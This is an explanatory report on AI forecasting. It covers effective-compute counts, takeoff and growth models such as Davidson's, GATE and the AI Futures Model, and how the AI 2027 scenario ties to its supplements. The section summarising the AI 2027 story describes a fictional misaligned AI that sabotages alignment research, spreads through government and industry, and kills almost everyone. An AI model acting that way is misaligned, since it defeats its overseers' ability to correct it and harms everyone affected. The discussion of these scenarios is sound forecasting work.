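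An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs and a threefold increase is about 0.5. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as many operations, and its new algorithms need only a third as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Counting in OOMs turns this multiplication into addition, giving a total of about 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 OOMs.

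### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner started with three OpenAI models, using compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase (OOM) | His comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10^21 | | Preschooler |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | About 2 | Elementary schooler |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | 1.5–2 | Smart high schooler |

He added 1 to 2 OOM for better algorithms over the same period, which brought the total to between 4.5 and 6 OOM of effective compute. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about 0.5 OOM a year, so he projected that four more years of both trends, to the end of 2027, would add about 4 OOM.

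In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's best guess was that effective compute would grow by 5 orders of magnitude (OOM) by the end of 2027, within a range of 3 to 6. The fifth OOM seems to come from spending plans, since he thought 2 OOM of growth in physical compute very likely by then and 3 plausible. His forecast depends on the fifth, because 4 OOM would fall short of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 that he expected to see repeated.

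The time a jump takes is

T = G / (c + a)

where G is the size of the jump, and c and a are the yearly gains from compute and algorithms, all in OOMs. The table starts the clock at the end of 2023, as his four years do.

| Yearly gain (OOM) | Growth per year | 4.5 OOM | 5 OOM | 6 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 times | August 2029 | March 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| 1.0 | 10 times | Mid-2028 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
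| 1.2 | 16 times | September 2027 | February 2028 | End of 2028 |

If growth slows from 1 OOM a year to 0.8, the 5 OOM jump takes 15 months longer, and if growth rises to 1.2, it takes 10 months less. The inputs are not known that precisely. Epoch's range for GPT-4's training compute alone spans a factor of five, which is almost 0.2 OOM a year when spread over four years.

Aschenbrenner also considered what he called "unhobbling", changes that let people get more out of an existing model, such as letting it reason step by step, giving it tools and training it on human feedback. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's base model completed 5 per cent of a set of practical tasks. Additional training raised this to 20 per cent, and further training, tools and supporting software raised it to nearly 40 per cent. Aschenbrenner admitted that such gains are hard to put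 on the same scale as compute. They are not included in the 5 OOM, though his story depends on them to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

In story-and-simulation, people turn the words of a story into numbers. Aschenbrenner went the other way, from a number to a story, using an analogy rather than a formula: if about 5 OOM took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a high schooler, another 5 should produce something that outperforms people with PhDs.

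### Adding the gains together

OOMs can be added together only if each gain is independent of the others. Patel and Han (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on every combination of model recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two barely interacted, and adding their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

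Together these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 0.27 OOM a year, roughly half of Aschenbrenner's figure. But the recipes were public, and a run of 10^19 FLOP is ten million times smaller than one of 10^26. Patel and Han also think model research was valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

That is a problem for the sum, because it means an algorithm's value depends on the amount of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. On a run of 10^25 FLOP, however, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

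Effective compute grew by 1.0 OOM that year, of which compute supplied 0.48. Algorithms supplied 0.52 by the first calculation and 0.40 by the second. The 0.12 difference exists only because compute and algorithms grew at the same time. The first figure is fine for extending a trend in which compute keeps growing. If compute stops growing, the algorithmic gain shrinks too, so total growth slows by more than compute's own contribution. Davidson expects the bias to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

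The count also depends on how gains are classified. Engineers work to keep ever larger clusters of chips busy. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an outsider would record the result as growth in compute, because the chips still run at about the same share of their top speed. That post put the gains from such engineering at up to 20-fold. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, put them at about 2-fold, a difference of one OOM.

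### What an order of magnitude buys

Aschenbrenner's count of effective compute covers base models, which have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

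Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table uses figures for four OpenAI models from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
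|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score puts many benchmarks on one scale, using a method that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues (2025). o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but a lower score.

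So effective compute in pretraining is a poor guide to ability on its own. This is a problem for the 5 OOM figure but supports Aschenbrenner's wider argument. In 2024 he wrote that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes over long stretches of reasoning, and that this could be worth several OOMs. OpenAI released its reasoning models later that year. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the best capability scores then started rising about twice as fast. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would therefore have underestimated the later scores.

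The trend in OpenAI's loss data also bends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the data as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5. At Aschenbrenner's rates, effective compute should have grown by nearly 3 OOM in that time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss then began to fall about seven times faster, starting in February 2026.

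The simplest explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research at once. If that is right, the long-run trend may be steadier than either half of the curve suggests. The measure may also be at fault, because OpenAI tested on a small set of its own code and changed how its models split up text along the way.

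Scores and losses are hard to put into a story because few readers know what a score of 149 means. METR uses the time horizon, which is measured in a more familiar unit, human working time. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

### How long compute can grow

Aschenbrenner didn't expect the count to keep rising this fast for long. He thought companies would be building clusters worth $100 billion or $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and that spending much more would be hard, if only because of the share of the economy it would take. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, at about 2 per cent a year, or less than 0.01 OOM. Switching to chips designed for AI was also a one-time gain. That leaves something like Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, at 0.1 to 0.15 OOM a year.

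If algorithms kept adding 0.5 OOM a year, the next 5 OOM would then take about eight years, and he expected algorithmic progress to slow too. This slowdown is the basis of his "this decade or bust" argument that if the current rapid growth doesn't produce AI that can do a researcher's job, such AI could be a long way off. Limits on power and chip supply could end the rapid growth sooner.

AI companies could run out of training data before they run out of money. Meta's Llama 3 trained on over 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and one large archive of the web holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Aschenbrenner thought there was "a very real chance" of a stall, but guessed that companies would overcome the shortage with synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Patel and Han's results make a shortage more concerning, because most of the gains in their small models came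 from better data.

### The count in December 2026

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates had typically been too high. These operations include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

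GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a 10^26 FLOP run more than three years later is only five times larger, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude.

| Yearly gain (OOM) | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 0.5 | About 0.2 |
| Algorithms | 0.5 | About 0.8 |
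| Sum | 1.0 | About 1.0 |

The totals match, although that is partly luck. The 0.2 comes from comparing one company's typical models with another company's flagship. Ho and colleagues worked from capability scores, so their 0.8 probably includes some of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, and adding unhobbling on top would count that part twice. Still, the total seems to have held up despite a large error in its parts, much as IIASA's Low scenario got total energy use about right and nuclear power badly wrong.

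Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments. Some of the algorithmic gain therefore comes from compute that isn't counted in the size of a training run. When AI helps with the research, the contributions of compute and algorithms become even harder to separate, and takeoff models are meant to represent that feedback.

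### Agent-1 and the real models

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the part set in late 2025, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 has a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 200 times GPT-4's compute, and about eight times what growth of 0.5 OOM a year would have produced by then. It is also at least 40 times (1.6 OOM) the compute of most Claude models released in 2026. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, closing that gap would take two years.

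The comparison is a little unfair to the scenario because Agent-1 is the leading company's biggest model, while Kaplan's statement covers only most of one company's models, and the others could be larger. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thinks Mythos probably used more than 10^26 FLOPs. If it used 10^27, Agent-1 used four times as much.

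A change of units can also produce a factor of four. Nesov lowered his guess for Anthropic's next, larger model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The first figure is for operations on 8-bit numbers and the second is for operations on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and take longer. By his account, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so the change of format could explain the whole reduction.

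The split between compute and algorithms also affects which actors a story can include. If progress depends mainly on very large training runs, only a few companies can take part, and governments can monitor their data centres. backslashN worries that the Claude figures undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

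## How do takeoff and growth models generate AI scenarios?

Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms would keep improving by about half an order of magnitude a year. That rate could change if AI systems do part of the research, so some forecasters calculate it inside a model instead of assuming it. A takeoff model estimates how long it takes to get from AI that automates some important kind of work, such as coding, to AI far beyond human ability. A growth model estimates how automation affects output, investment and wages. Both kinds produce curves and dates, and a writer has to supply the rest of the scenario.

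### The feedback loop

With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of research tasks. That speeds up research, which makes software more efficient and so yields more effective compute from the same chips. This loop slows down because good ideas get harder to find and because research still has to wait for the tasks AI can't do yet.

In *GATE* (2025), a paper describing its model of AI and the world economy, Epoch AI uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

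growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ

Here S is software efficiency, or how much more the same chips can do than at the start, and I is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because ten times the effort rarely produces ten times the progress. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant that modellers fit to recent progress.

Suppose AI already does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to S. Each doubling of S takes 2^(φ − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/φ, are above 1, and slows down if they are below 1. The table assumes λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

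| Doubling of software efficiency | Months it takes, r = 2 | Total months, r = 2 | Months it takes, r = 0.8 | Total months, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 20.5 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 26.5 | 17.0 | 43.2 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 87.4 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 39.7 | 57.1 | 295.4 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, which takes a little over three years if r is 2 and almost 25 years if r is 0.8. If r is 2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. GATE avoids this by slowing growth as software approaches an assumed maximum efficiency.

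With r at 0.8, progress fades only because the number of chips is fixed. If the company keeps buying chips, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of the chips, which here is four times. A takeoff that fades in a model with fixed hardware may therefore continue in one where hardware grows.

Until AI can do every task, the tasks left to people limit how fast the work gets done. If AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly and people spend all their time on the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as fast when it does 99 per cent. Thomas Kwa uses this rule in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Researchers also need chips for experiments, so Kwa multiplies labour by compute, each raised to a power below 1. With a power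 of 0.25 for labour, which is within his range, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only about threefold if compute stays the same.

### Four models and their inputs

Davidson (2023) built a takeoff model for the foundation Open Philanthropy, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI wrote the code and later built another model, GATE. Its website *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the settings of Davidson's model. The economists Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled growth and wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task humans can. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025.

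| Model | What the modellers set (exogenous) | What the model calculates (endogenous) | Most influential choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Compute needed to automate all tasks, growth in spending | Automation, progress in chips and software, length of takeoff | The compute gap between automating some tasks and automating all of them |
| GATE | Compute needed to automate all tasks, returns to research, how much people value the future | Spending on AI, automation, economic growth | The same gap, for the speed of automation |
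| Korinek and Suh | The pace of automation, how difficult tasks are | Output, wages, investment | Whether AI ever runs out of harder tasks to automate |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Supply of chips, number of human staff, the ability that counts as automating coding | Automation of coding, quality of AI's research judgement, dates of milestones | Whether AI's time horizon grows at a steady or an accelerating rate |

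### The gap between some tasks and all tasks

Davidson first estimates how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do every task, partly by comparison with the human brain. He then estimates how much less would be enough for AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, crossing it would take four years at Aschenbrenner's rate of one order of magnitude a year, or less if AI speeds up research along the way.

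Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains the framework and its main result, that AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within a year. Progress is continuous but still very fast.

The length of this takeoff depends heavily on a gap that nobody can measure before AI has crossed it. The dates depend on more ordinary data, such as growth in compute and algorithms. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating it for faster growth in both moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about a decade came from new data, with no change to the equations.

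GATE uses the same two quantities. If full automation takes 10^34 FLOP of effective compute and the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, automation begins to rise at 10^30 FLOP. Each further order of magnitude automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start.

GATE also calculates spending. An imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and hardware and software research, then divides the chips between training AI and running it. The planner makes these choices to maximize people's long-run benefit from consumption.

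*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, think that growth rate is extremely unlikely. They contrast the planner's spending with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Nobody invested anything like $25 trillion in 2025, so one of the conditions for the 2027 figure was not met.

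They also tried three optional restraints: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers can't move to other tasks. With all three on, growth still reaches 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks. They left them out of the default version partly because adding bottlenecks until the answer looks reasonable could build that answer into the model.

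The default numbers from Epoch AI's model are unusable as a forecast, and Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a qualitative description. The more useful finding is that growth can speed up long before full automation. In the default runs, it may exceed 20 per cent when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Epoch AI also suggests changing the settings slightly whenever a result looks strange. The program sometimes fails to find the best plan, so a writer who builds a story on one odd run could be explaining a computing error.

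GATE's structure also rules out some stories. In the model, software efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 per cent. GATE therefore can't represent a secret breakthrough inside one company while the rest of the economy carries on as before. The AI Futures Model can, but it doesn't track the wider economy.

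### Four scenarios for wages

In their main version, Korinek and Suh assume that the hardest task a machine can do gets harder at a steady rate, so the model doesn't calculate AI progress. Their four scenarios differ in how difficult human tasks are.

| Scenario | What Korinek and Suh assume | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, forever | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise with it |
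| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

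The two AGI scenarios are based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. His verbal estimate became two model settings, much as stories become model inputs in the story-and-simulation approach.

Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. As long as some necessary tasks need people, adding machines makes people's work more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, people crowd into the few tasks left and compete with machines for the rest, so their pay falls to what a machine would earn for the same work. In the "bout of automation" scenario, investment eventually catches up and labour becomes scarce again.

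The 18 per cent growth rate takes one line to reproduce:

(0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18

Here 0.5 is what a unit of capital produces in a year, 0.1 is the share that wears out, 0.04 measures people's impatience, and 2 measures their reluctance to let consumption change much over time. If a unit of capital produced 0.4 instead, growth would be 13 per cent. None of the four numbers describes AI. The assumptions about AI determine when the economy reaches this path, but growth on it would be 18 per cent whether automation took five years or twenty.

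The model's extensions matter more for scenario stories. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of total income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. In another extension, society reserves some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these jobs can keep wages growing after machines become able to do all work. Slowing automation can also help workers, but it reduces output by a growing amount. Korinek (2024) concludes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that economic policy needs to be adaptive because the scenarios differ so starkly.

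### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model follows a leading AI company through three stages.

1. AI takes over coding, until an "Automated Coder" could replace the company's entire coding staff.
2. AI gets better at research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which matches the best human researchers and makes all of them unnecessary.
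3. AI improves itself without human researchers, possibly until it reaches superintelligence and is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

To forecast when AI will automate coding, the group estimated the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and used METR's time-horizon measurements to calculate when AI would reach it. The group thinks each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. The forecast depends heavily on this assumption. METR's Kwa found that changing how quickly the doublings speed up could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

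In the December 2025 version, Eli Lifland's settings gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland then used his judgement to move it to mid-2032, allowing for unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages. These results put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the models the group had published with AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of AI 2027, felt that the milestone was closer but mostly went with the model. He still expected much the same sequence of events as in AI 2027, so the model mainly changed the timing of his story, by perhaps a year or two.

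The group also adjusts its takeoff results by hand. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 43 per cent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. Publishing both figures lets readers distinguish the model's result from Lifland's judgement, which IIASA's readers could not do.

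In the third stage, the outcome depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In Lifland's median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take about 20 per cent longer than the last, as in the r = 0.8 columns above. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland's settings therefore allow both a takeoff lasting months and one that stalls until the company gets more chips.

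Kwa's simpler model provides the kind of check that Keepin applied to IIASA. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa left out time horizons and research taste, built the model in about 15 hours, and got a median of 2032 for automating 99 per cent of AI research. The extra detail in the AI Futures Model seems to matter little for the rough date of automation, although it matters for what happens afterwards. But the two models' agreement is weak evidence that the date is right, because Kwa took his settings partly from other timelines models and from asking around. His dates are most sensitive to how fast ideas get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks, and both are still highly uncertain.

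### Two revisions in 2026

In April 2026 the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added newly tested AI systems to the data and switched to METR's revised measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

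A simplified example separates the two changes. If AI can now do one-hour tasks and each doubling of task length takes the same time, reaching tasks of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one working year saves another six months. Most of the total shift comes from the faster trend, but about a quarter comes from the lower target, which is based on one person's impression of one system.

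In August the group changed its anchor, the measurement that sets how capable an Automated Coder has to be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two anchors, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times as fast an AI company's engineers work with AI as without it), and gave uplift the most weight.

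The simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers:

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and d is the number of months in which (uplift − 1) doubles. The top row of the table has Kokotajlo's median estimates, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

| Uplift today | Doubling time (months) | Uplift with an Automated Coder | Date, counting from August 2026 |
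|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | April 2030 |

The target matters much less than it did with time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only four months. Today's uplift matters far more, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4 in an internal survey, and may well be too high. The choice between these sources moves the date by more than two years.

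All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the anchors are less independent than they look, because he estimated the settings for each one himself and all three run through the same model with the same assumptions about chips. The group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

| Median date for the Automated Coder | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
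|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 |

The three forecasters use the same model, but their August medians are more than two years apart. Lifland gives a 10 per cent chance that the Automated Coder arrives after October 2070. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again in November 2026, announcing an intelligence explosion in 2027 in the title of the update.

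*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also corrected the model's earlier assumption that better algorithms improve a company's AI immediately. The August version simulates the training run the company needs before it can benefit from them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### From a run to a story

A single model run gives a writer a timetable. If the r = 2 run from the first table begins in January 2029, software efficiency doubles by January 2030 and again by September 2030. By April 2032, a doubling takes about two weeks. The writer can describe a company whose annual plan is out of date by spring, and later one whose managers approve experiments they have no time to understand. The writer has to invent these details about the company, because the equation contains only efficiency and effort.

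The writer also chooses which run to base the story on. The AI Futures Model produces many simulations with different settings, and a takeoff of a few months makes a more exciting plot than one that stalls for years. A story based on one run should at least state how many of the other runs had a similar outcome.

These models mostly leave out politics. GATE's planner acts for the whole world, so no company can rush out a product or hold one back to beat a rival, which Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations. The AI Futures Model omits elections, spies and public anger. A story can include a government taking over a laboratory, and the writer can then ask how that would affect the supply of chips.

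Accidents and failures of control are also hard to model. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thinks weak judgement and alignment (how reliably AI systems do what people intend) could delay the Automated Coder even if the systems' technical skill keeps growing. He treats this as a reason to doubt the model's dates. A writer could turn the problem into a scene in which engineers stop trusting code that passes every test.

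A deliberate slowdown is easier to put into a model, but somebody has to decide on it first. Since August the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out any slowdown by governments or companies. GATE's users can cap the size of training runs or tax chips. In the r = 2 run, halving the number of chips increases the time for ten doublings from about 40 months to 79. The calculation doesn't cover why every company would obey the limit, who would inspect the data centres, or what would happen if one country refused.

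In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story in which AI development pauses at about the level of the top human experts. A month later, the new simulation of training runs allowed the group to estimate how policies that reduce AI developers' compute would change its forecasts. The group would complete a round of story-and-simulation if it ran the model with the limits described in the story, then revised the story where the results differ from it.

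## How closely is the AI 2027 story tied to its forecasts?

The AI Futures Project published five supplements with AI 2027 in April 2025, covering compute, timelines, takeoff, the goals that AI systems might develop, and the security of AI companies. According to the project's *Research* page, which introduces them, the story "relies on several key forecasts". The authors have since described a looser link that varies by supplement.

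### The story

By early 2026, AI helps OpenBrain improve its software 1.5 times as fast as human researchers could alone. China steals the company's best model in early 2027, which tightens the race. In March 2027 OpenBrain has AI that outperforms its best coders, and by December it has superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and one of them quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company managers then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, misaligned AI spreads through government and industry, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and develops systems that do what people intended.

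Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Picking the most likely event for each month would not have achieved that. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month, it has a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once in two years, but a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it. Lifland thinks the group should probably have included more such events.

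The group also tried to write a slowdown ending that would still go well if alignment took longer than two or three months, but they could not make the politics between countries realistic, a problem they could not have learned about from any of the supplements.

### Compute

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that the world had 10 million H100e of computing capacity for AI in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027. In this projection, capacity grows about 2.25 times a year because chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful each year and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The two steps that limit production are packaging, which joins processors to memory, and making the fast memory itself. Dean expected capacity for both to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

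The leading AI company's share of the world's compute also rises, from about 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to as much as 20 per cent at the end of 2027. Because the world's stock grows tenfold and the company's share fourfold, the company ends up with 40 times as much compute. In annual terms, the stock grows by a factor of 2.25 and the share by a factor of 1.5, so the company's compute grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year, or 39 over three years.

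The later parts of the supplement depend much more on the story.

| Part | Example of a result | Does it assume the story? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 100 million H100e in the world by the end of 2027 | Very little |
| Who has the chips | 15–20% for the leading company | A little |
| What the leading company uses them for | Research experiments rise from 4% to 35% of its compute | Yes |
| AI researchers | 600,000 copies at work in late 2027 | Yes |
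| Training runs, money and power | 2 × 10^28 FLOP for the model Agent-2 | Largely |

Experiments take up 35 per cent of the company's compute because AI does the research in the story, so labour is plentiful and compute for testing ideas is scarce. If AI mostly did office work for customers, the company would probably divide its chips differently. The table of AI researchers even includes the story's milestones, with superhuman coders in the first half of 2027 and superintelligence in the last quarter. These figures show what the story would involve, but they are not evidence that it will happen.

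The story also affects the more independent parts. Dean assumed that AI would help design chips in 2027, which raises the average chip produced that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the power of an H100 of the same size. This makes little difference to the total.

The compute used in the training runs is easy to recalculate. Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027, when the world has about 38 million H100e. The company has 14 per cent of those and uses 36 per cent of its share for training, or about 1.9 million. If each runs at 40 per cent of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second, eleven months of training uses about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is close to the published figure and about a thousand times GPT-4's compute.

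Lifland told AXRP that the group "basically just ported" the compute forecast into the scenario. Most of that work was finished early, and the group could adjust a compute figure later without rewriting the plot. This is the closest AI 2027 comes to model-first linking.

### Two ways to date the superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. With 5 per cent of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers.

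One method extrapolates METR's time horizons. It starts from the 15-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an 80 per cent success rate. It assumes that the horizon then doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between the trend since 2019 (about 7 months) and the trend since 2024 (3.5 months). Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work, and Jurkovic chose six weeks.

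They also had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that it would stay the same, a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last, and a 10 per cent chance that each would take 10 per cent longer. The simulation then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the ones they have released, and sped up progress as AI helped with research.

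The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then added the time needed to go from doing well on the test to doing the job. The table gives their median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also took part.

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
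|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this fast and cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
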